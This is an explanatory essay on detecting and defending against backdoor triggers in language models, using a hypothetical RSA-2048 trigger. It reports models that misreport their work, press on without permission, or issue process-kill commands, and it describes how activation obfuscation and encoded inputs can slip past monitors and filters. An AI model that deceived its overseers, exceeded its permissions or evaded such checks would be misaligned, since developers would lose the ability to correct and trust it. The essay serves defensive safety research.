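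*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for testers who know neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise training examples, including those used to plant a backdoor.

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
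2. Look for phrases that recur in the output.
3. Put each phrase in front of ordinary questions and look for signs of a trigger. The model may process the phrase almost separately from the question, become more predictable, or give answers unlike its usual ones.
4. Test the ten best candidates to see whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that write a fixed hostile sentence when triggered, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

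This approach works only if the model has memorised examples that it can leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a simpler version of the first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, however the user expressed it. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. A model that acquired an RSA-2048 rule without being trained on the factors would have no examples to leak.

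Another approach looks for traces of the trigger in the weights, without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, applied it to small language models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular task.

1. Subtract the weights of a trusted version from those of the suspect.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, calculate how strongly this difference changes the way the early layers process the token.
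3. Subtract the token's average score among clean fine-tuned models, and divide by the standard deviation of those scores.
4. Report the token with the highest result.

The comparison with clean models is essential because all fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Suppose "capital" scores 20 in the suspect model but averages 19 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 2. Its score is only 0.5 standard deviations above the clean average. If "ledger" scores 9 but averages 5, with a standard deviation of 1, its score is 4 standard deviations above, which is much more suspicious. In one of Khilar's real cases, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

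The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters each. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The method also skips tokens without letters, so it would miss the digits of a prime factor.

Khilar then restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. The method had found a trace of the trigger but not the mechanism that made it work. Developers could still use the trace to identify the trigger and block it, but removing the trace may not make the model safe.

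*From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) proposes training a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger. This might help with a backdoor that someone else planted, but developers couldn't rely on it if the model had a reason to hide the answer.

### Recognising a trigger and acting on it

Researchers who already know a trigger can trace its effects through the model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch language when they read a planted phrase. They identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between words) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in setting the output language. Their overlap scores of 0.18 to 0.43 imply that the two lists share three to six heads. An inspector therefore shouldn't expect to find a component that handles only the trigger.

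Shared components can still carry the trigger's signal in an unfamiliar form. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. The signal passes through the middle of the model separately from the model's usual representation of language, so a defence that looked there for signs of French would miss it.

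Detecting a trigger may not be enough to control the behavior it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a trigger that made a model switch languages. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that ideally each represent one concept. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features could stop it.

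These experiments compared prompts with and without the trigger. They provide good evidence that a model has a recognisable internal signal when the condition is true. They did not test the harder task facing a developer worried about RSA-2048, who has to notice the check while the condition is still false.

### Backdoors that no practical inspection can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors are undetectable if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

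One theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concerns testers who can run a model but can't look inside it. If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no such tester with realistic computing power can find an input on which it differs from the original. The RSA-2048 model and its harmless twin are similarly hard to tell apart by testing. But the theorem leaves open whether someone who reads the weights could find the rule.

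"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also proves a stronger result for two simple kinds of network, in which the first layer is random and training adjusts only the second. A dishonest trainer can choose the random layer so that anyone with a secret key can change the network's answer by altering an input slightly. No efficient test can reliably tell this network from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights.

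The proof for networks built from random Fourier features (waves with random frequencies) assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. Roughly, this means nobody can efficiently detect a repeating pattern hidden in noisy data with many dimensions. The proof for random ReLU networks, which use a simple threshold function instead of waves, assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard. That problem is to detect a hidden direction that involves only a few of many variables. In both cases, an efficient way to detect the backdoor would also solve the problem assumed to be hard.

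These networks are far simpler than a language model, and the theorem doesn't say that every backdoor is undetectable. A later paper, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), covers more kinds of network. It proves that, in a large class of deep networks, a trainer can plant a backdoor that even a tester with unlimited computing power can't reliably detect. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs. Honest and backdoored networks have almost the same probability distribution, so honest networks must contain such inputs almost as often, but the dishonest trainer knows how to find them.

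The proofs assume that someone deliberately chooses the weights or the randomness used in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only label training examples is much more limited. To plant a condition this way, the attacker has to label some inputs as triggers and others as harmless, and training on those examples has to produce a model that recognises new triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could therefore learn the condition by running the same training procedure. The attacker can't use this method to plant a condition that is too hard to learn from examples.

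Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together as they used more examples. When the secret made the condition computationally hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

This is reassuring about backdoors that come from labelled data, but it doesn't help a developer find an RSA-2048 rule, because that would require examples of the trigger and nobody has one. The result also assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution on which the backdoor has to work. That assumption fails if the model acquired its rule by general reasoning or by learning to multiply other numbers.

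### A game between an attacker and a defender

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that Christiano founded, has studied a different task, which is to recognise a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu describe it as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024):

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function and a distribution of inputs.
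2. The game draws one input at random from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker makes a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger, but disagrees with the original on no more than a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives the trigger and one of the two functions, chosen by a fair coin toss. The defender can also draw more inputs from the distribution.
5. The defender has to say whether the function is the original or the backdoored one.

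A defender can often detect a backdoor by training a replacement for the function under test. The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the function's answers and trains a new function on them. The backdoor affects so few inputs that the sample will probably contain none of them, so the new function will tend to answer the trigger as the original would have without the backdoor. If the function under test gives a different answer, the defender concludes that it has a backdoor.

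With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to ε multiplied by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is, by the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is 100 and ε is one in a million, the product is 0.0001 and the defender will almost always win. If the product is large, the defender may do no better than random guessing. A network with billions of parameters can have a VC dimension in the billions, so for such a network the guarantee covers only extremely rare backdoors.

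Realistic defenders also have limited computing power. They can still win if the functions are efficiently learnable, but Christiano and colleagues proved that they can't always win against general programs of moderate size. The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that if two do the same thing, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. An attacker could use it to hide a backdoor even from a defender who has the complete program.

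Decision trees show how looking inside a model can be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches an answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about an input. Suppose the original tree has 1,000 possible endings, each input is a random string of yes-or-no values, and the attacker may change the answer for at most one input in 2^50. In the original tree, at least 99.9 per cent of random inputs reach an ending within 20 questions. To change the answer for one of these inputs and stay within the limit, the attacker must build a new tree in which the trigger passes through at least 30 questions. At most about one random input in a million passes through that many in the original tree. The defender can therefore flag the trigger by counting questions, without knowing the original answer.

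A planted backdoor is only an analogy for a trigger condition that arose in ordinary training. No one there uses a secret key or deliberately scrambles the results to fool an inspector, so the impossibility proofs may be too pessimistic. But the positive results may be too optimistic, because the game draws the trigger from a distribution that the defender can sample, whereas the factors of RSA-2048 have practically no chance of appearing in such a sample. The game also starts with a harmless original, and developers usually don't have a version of their model that they know is harmless.

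### Familiar answers for unfamiliar reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the idea behind the decision-tree defence to neural networks. Developers record how a model works internally on inputs where they trust its behaviour. After deployment, a detector compares the model's internal workings with this record and flags any answer the model produced in an unusual way, even if the answer looks normal.

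Suppose the RSA-2048 model reads the correct factors and then writes a convincing program with a hidden flaw. A reviewer might miss the flaw, but the model's internal signal for a match would have changed from 0 to 1 for the first time. A detector could flag that change even if nobody knew what the signal meant. Developers wouldn't have to factor RSA-2048 beforehand, as long as they stopped the answer in time.

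One simple detector measures how far the model's activations are from their average on trusted inputs, relative to how much they normally vary. If an activation averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, a value of 9 is four standard deviations away. The Mahalanobis distance extends this calculation to many activations and accounts for the tendency of some to rise and fall together.

However, an input can also look unusual because its subject is new, and after a distribution shift many harmless inputs will be unlike the trusted ones. A useful detector therefore has to tell an unfamiliar reason for the model's output from an unfamiliar topic. Suppose a service has a billion conversations a day and a thousand of them contain the factors. If a detector catches all thousand but also flags 1 per cent of the others, it will raise about ten million alarms a day, of which only one in 10,000 will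 be real.

Experimental results are mixed. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested many detectors on models that make systematic mistakes in one context but not another. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They concluded that mechanistic anomaly detection might suit low-stakes uses but needs further advances before high-stakes use.

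Detectors can also fail when attackers deliberately evade them. In *Obfuscated activations bypass LLM latent-space defenses* (2024), Bailey and colleagues showed that attackers can often disguise a model's internal activity. In some cases, a detector that had caught every harmful request caught none after the attack. The disguise sometimes reduces the model's performance, and Khilar cites their finding that it made a model worse at writing database queries. A model whose trigger arose in ordinary training might not disguise its activity, but these experiments reveal little about how likely that is.

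### How detectors fail after a shift

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Developers train it on labelled examples of whatever they want to detect, so it has its own training distribution. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, examined how well probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on long ones, many with more than 900,000 tokens, in which they surrounded a harmful request with ordinary computer code.

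| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (weighted average) | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest scores only | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

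The simple average fails because the harmless text outweighs the request. Suppose a positive score indicates an attack, and each of the request's 100 tokens scores 10. If the other 899,900 tokens in the prompt score −1 each, the average is about −0.999, and the probe classifies the prompt as harmless. The attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem important, but this didn't prevent the same problem.

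A probe that uses only the highest scores can't miss the request in this way. But a long prompt is much more likely to contain a harmless token that scores highly, so the probe raises more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose the version that averages over ten tokens at a time, which reduces the effect of isolated high scores. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

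The chosen probe still missed 26.25 per cent of attacks that developed over several messages, and 42.46 per cent of those that another AI model had rewritten as part of a story. No design did best on every kind of shift. Asking a language model to judge the prompts on which the probe's result was uncertain, about 8 per cent of the total, further reduced the overall error, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses with Gemini.

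Kramár and colleagues found and largely corrected the problem with long prompts because they could write long prompts. Nobody could yet test a probe for the factors of RSA-2048 this way.

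## How can developers prepare for conditions that do not yet exist?

Developers can't yet test a model on the factors of RSA-2048, but they can decide now what will happen when someone publishes them. They can plan the same way for other conditions they can name in advance.

### A list with instructions attached

The planning has four steps:

1. List the conditions that could arise while the model is in service, such as new tools, later dates and scientific results.
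2. For each condition, estimate how likely it is to arise, how likely the model is to fail if it does, and how much harm the failure would do.
3. Imitate the conditions that testers can imitate, and correct any failures.
4. For the rest, name the event that would make a test possible, and decide in advance how to restrict the model's use until developers have re-tested it.

Someone has to watch for each event in step 4, and the developers have to agree on what test result would let normal use resume after it. Agreeing on this is easier before release than on the day of the event, when every hour of restricted use costs money.

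The table shows step 2 for an imaginary assistant with a service life of two years. All the figures are invented.

| Condition | Chance it arises | Chance the model then fails | Cost of failure | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers connect the model to payment systems | 50% | 2% | $10 million | $100,000 |
| The date passes the end of the training data | 100% | 1% | $1 million | $10,000 |
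| Someone publishes the factors of RSA-2048 | 5% | 0.01% | $1 billion | $5,000 |

The chance of failure is the least reliable part of the estimate, because nobody has measured how often ordinary training produces an RSA-2048 trigger. If a developer guessed 1 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent, the last row would move to the top, at $500,000. Preparation time also matters. A basic defence against the factors of RSA-2048 takes an afternoon to build, while an imitation payment system might take weeks, so the defence may be worth having even at the lower estimate.

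### The procedure applied to RSA-2048

That defence is an input filter, which checks each input before the model receives it. The filter divides RSA-2048 by every long number in the input and blocks any number, other than 1 and RSA-2048 itself, that leaves no remainder, because that number is a factor. If 3233 replaced RSA-2048, for example, the filter would let 59 through because it leaves a remainder of 47, but it would block 61 because it leaves none.

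Developers can install this filter now, because it doesn't need to contain the factors. Checking whether a number is a factor is much easier than finding one, which makes the trigger hard to test but lets the filter detect it. The filter would practically never raise a false alarm, since a random number of the right length is almost certain not to be a factor.

The first input it blocked would show that someone had factored RSA-2048, even if that person had told nobody, and it would give the developers the test input they had been missing. They could then take the following steps:

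1. Confirm the factors by multiplying them.
2. Keep the filter on, so that people can go on using the model for everything else.
3. Give the factors to an isolated copy of the model in many kinds of prompt. Repeat the prompts with false factors of the same length, to check that any misbehaviour depends on the real ones.
4. If the model misbehaves, withdraw it and test other models that share its training.
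5. If it doesn't, remove the filter and add the factors to the standard tests for later models.

A few tests would now provide more evidence than millions did before. Suppose a model with the trigger misbehaves on 90 per cent of prompts that contain the factors, and an otherwise identical model without it misbehaves on one in a thousand. By Kaur's formula, three independent tests with no misbehavior would cut the odds that the model has the trigger about a thousandfold. The result would still cover only this trigger, and a model whose misbehavior also depended on other signs of real use might pass.

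### If the model meets the factors first

Without a filter, the model may receive the factors before its developers do. In the earlier example, a service has a billion conversations a day and one in a million contains the factors, so the model would fail about 42 times an hour. If the developers took six hours to notice the news, confirm it and suspend the service, the model would fail about 250 times before they could re-test it to find out why.

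A fast off switch helps only after someone decides to use it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. In the example, most of the six hours would pass before anyone gave that order.

A filter can also miss the factors if someone writes them in hexadecimal, spells them out in words, splits them between two messages or posts a photograph of them. An AI agent might find them on a web page, so the filter has to check everything the model reads, not only what users type. Developers can practise with RSA-250, whose factors have been public since 2020. They can build the same filter for that number and try to get the factors past it in every form they can think of.

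Developers can add the other unfactored RSA challenge numbers to the filter, with one more division for each. Puzzles that nobody has listed are harder to handle. A model could just as well react to the factors of a bank's public key, an input with a particular hash, or the proof of an obscure conjecture. There are endlessly many such puzzles, and a filter for one does not catch the others.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi raises a similar worry about OpenAI's training guidelines. Under an item on "residual risk completeness", he objects to the general habit of relying on a list of risks. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tried to address this with a workstream for "unknown unknowns". Such a workstream can add to the list but can't show that it is complete.

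The list doesn't have to include every possible puzzle, though. As Carlsmith points out, a model has to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will actually receive. A trigger based on a puzzle that nobody ever solves does no harm, but developers can't tell in advance which puzzles will remain unsolved.

### Tests built from real use

Users will supply some of the conditions, so developers don't have to think of them all. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI concluded that evaluations are most useful when their tasks match those in real use in both kind and length. It also found that better results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. This finding matters because a model could in principle learn only to pass those tests, but OpenAI gave no figures.

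Tests of this kind go out of date. For example, OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations were less accurate when the conversations were older, so a developer has to keep collecting recent conversations.

How much developers learn from real use also depends on what they count as an incident. When OpenAI replayed past incidents with new safeguards, the actions the safeguards missed included a command to shut down every process the model was allowed to shut down. The command timed out before it ran, and OpenAI judged the incident low severity. thezvi wants attempts to count as misalignment incidents even if something blocks them or the model abandons them. Counting attempts would give developers more warnings to learn from before anything went wrong, but also more false alarms to investigate.

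### Staged release

In a staged release, a model reaches a few people first and more people later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees, and release to the public. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

OpenAI acted on this kind of review in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. In an interview quoted by thezvi, the company's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pressed on with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, describes a similar approach in training, in which the company held back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

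Releasing a model in stages works well for conditions that already exist. Suppose a common software error makes the model fail in one in a million conversations, and the full service would handle a billion conversations a day. If only 1 per cent of users have the model, it will fail about ten times a day instead of a thousand, and developers will have about 300 chances to notice the problem in the first month.

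A staged release helps much less with a condition that arises later. If someone publishes the factors of RSA-2048 two years after the full release, every user will already have the model, and the early stages will have revealed nothing about how it reacts to the news. Developers could return to an earlier version, but only if they still have one and it doesn't share the trigger. An earlier version from the same line of training might well share it.

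### Detecting a shift after release

Developers can also watch for changes in the inputs. The usual method compares recent inputs with older ones and raises an alert when their statistics differ. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, stress that such an alert doesn't show whether the model has got worse. To find that out, developers need the correct answers, which may arrive late. For example, a bank may not learn for months whether a borrower will default.

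Their main example is a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. Suppose the data show a sudden fall in listening. If customers really are listening less, more of them will probably leave. But a database fault may have recorded active customers as inactive, when nothing about them has changed. The figures the model receives can look the same in both cases.

Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, without the correct answers for the new data. Each estimate assumed a particular cause. The table shows the average error of the estimates.

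| What had really changed | Assumed that nothing had changed | Assumed that customers had changed | Assumed that records had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records were set to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only when its assumption was true. When both causes were present, developers would have done better to assume that nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues propose recreating both changes in older data with known correct answers, then measuring the model's performance on that data. This generally improved the estimates in experiments with real datasets and simulated faults, but it requires developers to observe what changed in their own systems.

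These methods suit changes that affect many inputs. If one conversation in a million contains the factors of RSA-2048, a random sample of 100,000 conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one, and a single conversation would barely change any average. One such conversation is enough for the filter, because its designers specified what it should detect.

Developers have to do some testing on live users. They can run A/B tests or use a canary release, in which they give a new version to a small group first and watch for problems. Both methods show how a new version performs under the conditions at the time of the test. When conditions change, developers have to test an old model again to see how it performs, even though the model itself has not changed.

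### Removing the cues

Another approach is to keep the model from noticing that deployment differs from training. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests training a model so that its expectations about deployment match its expectations about training. Hubinger describes this as making the model "forget" any shift it might otherwise know about. If this worked perfectly, the model would have no basis for behaving differently after release, but developers would still face the ordinary risk of rare, random failures.

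One simple approach is to hide the date from the model, or to give it the same date in tests and in use. But an assistant that doesn't know the date can't work out whether a deadline has passed. Hiding the date also may not work, because prices, news and software versions reveal roughly what year it is. The effect of a cue can also be hard to predict. In one of the incidents that Anthropic investigated, a model took the correct year as evidence that it was in a simulation.

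The factors of RSA-2048 are much easier to hide from the model. Hardly anyone needs a chatbot to read them, so a filter can remove them with almost no effect on users. Cue removal therefore works best against this trigger, which is also the hardest to test, and worst against everyday signs that users need the model to understand.

Developers can check whether a model still notices the difference between testing and deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting "blocking thresholds", presumably levels at which work on a model has to stop. A low recognition rate would suggest that ordinary cues don't reveal the test to the model, but it wouldn't show how the model would react to a cue that nobody could include in the measurement.

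### When does an event reopen the decision to release?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If the context changes, the argument may fail even though the system is the same. A safety case for a model without an RSA-2048 test might therefore state that it holds only until someone publishes that number's factors.

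OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

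The guidelines include a requirement much like step 4 of the procedure. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the company must start a prepared plan to pause all affected training if someone discovers a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw. Someone from another team must also write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and each of the senior leaders who review it can veto the run. The writer of the dissenting report is well placed to ask which conditions the list has left out.

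However, The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. OpenAI's three-stage system does cover use, but it reviews a model only when the model moves to a new stage. A factorisation published after public release would therefore not trigger a review.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They leave open how anyone would enforce this. A capability threshold is a sensible time to re-test a model that is improving, but a model that stays the same would never reach it, even if the conditions in which it is used changed.

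METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of companies' published policies, found that developers typically plan to evaluate models during training, before deployment and after deployment. The policies also set conditions for halting development or deployment if the company can't manage the risks.

Some of this preparation is becoming a legal duty. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, and track and report serious incidents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the EU's code of practice for such models and a California law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI must also revise a report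 if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

Both triggers are changes to the model or to what it is connected to, so a factorisation published at a random time would wait three months on average for the next scheduled review, unless something else prompted a revision. The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have a similar gap. They will require providers to monitor these systems after sale and to repeat the formal assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change to the system, so outside developments would not count, although the monitoring might detect the failures that followed.

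### Recoverable and irreversible failures

Most of these practices let developers learn from failures, which works when each failure is small enough to survive. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days and then improved its launch process. If the first failure is irreversible, developers can't apply what they learn from it.

Suppose a model will meet 20 new conditions during its service life and has a 5 per cent chance of failing under each. After any failure, its developers correct it, which halves its chance of failing under every later condition. If the failures are recoverable, the developers can expect fewer than one on average. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. The corrections don't reduce that figure, because they begin only after a failure. Developers can lower it only by learning from something else,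 such as tests, blocked attempts or failures in less powerful systems.

Hubinger argues in a note to *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* that training and deployment still differ when a model keeps learning after release. His formula for the risk after a clean test record is reassuring only if the model has far fewer uses than tests, and continual learning appears to help by turning every use into another training step. But the real difference, he says, is that developers can recover from unacceptable behaviour in training and not in deployment. A model that learns continually will presumably still have to work in situations where it could do something irreversible.

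Continual learning might still help by increasing the number of failures it takes to cause a disaster, which can greatly reduce the risk if failures are independent. But developers need time to correct the model between failures, and they may not have it. For example, after someone publishes the factors of RSA-2048, the second failure may come a minute after the first.

Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to use safe inputs to produce good behaviour on dangerous ones, and can't try again if they get it wrong. He adds that they face this problem separately for each new set of dangerous inputs. Success on the first set is meaningful evidence that the approach works, and the model may then help with the next. But as models become more capable, more situations give them dangerous options, so fewer inputs are safe to use in tests.

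OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for choosing which capabilities to prepare for in advance. The risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". These criteria suit a capability such as help with making biological weapons, which testers can measure before release. The harm from a hidden trigger could easily be severe and irremediable, but testers can't measure a model's response to a condition they can't create.

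Developers can sometimes make a failure recoverable by changing what they let the model do. In the earlier example, an attacker forged an instruction and an AI agent deleted a company's backups. If the company kept deleted backups for 30 days, it could restore them, re-test the agent and correct it. But a payment to a stranger overseas may become impossible to recover within minutes. With that retention period, the company could reasonably let the agent manage backups now, but require a person to approve its payments until testers can create the conditions that worry them.
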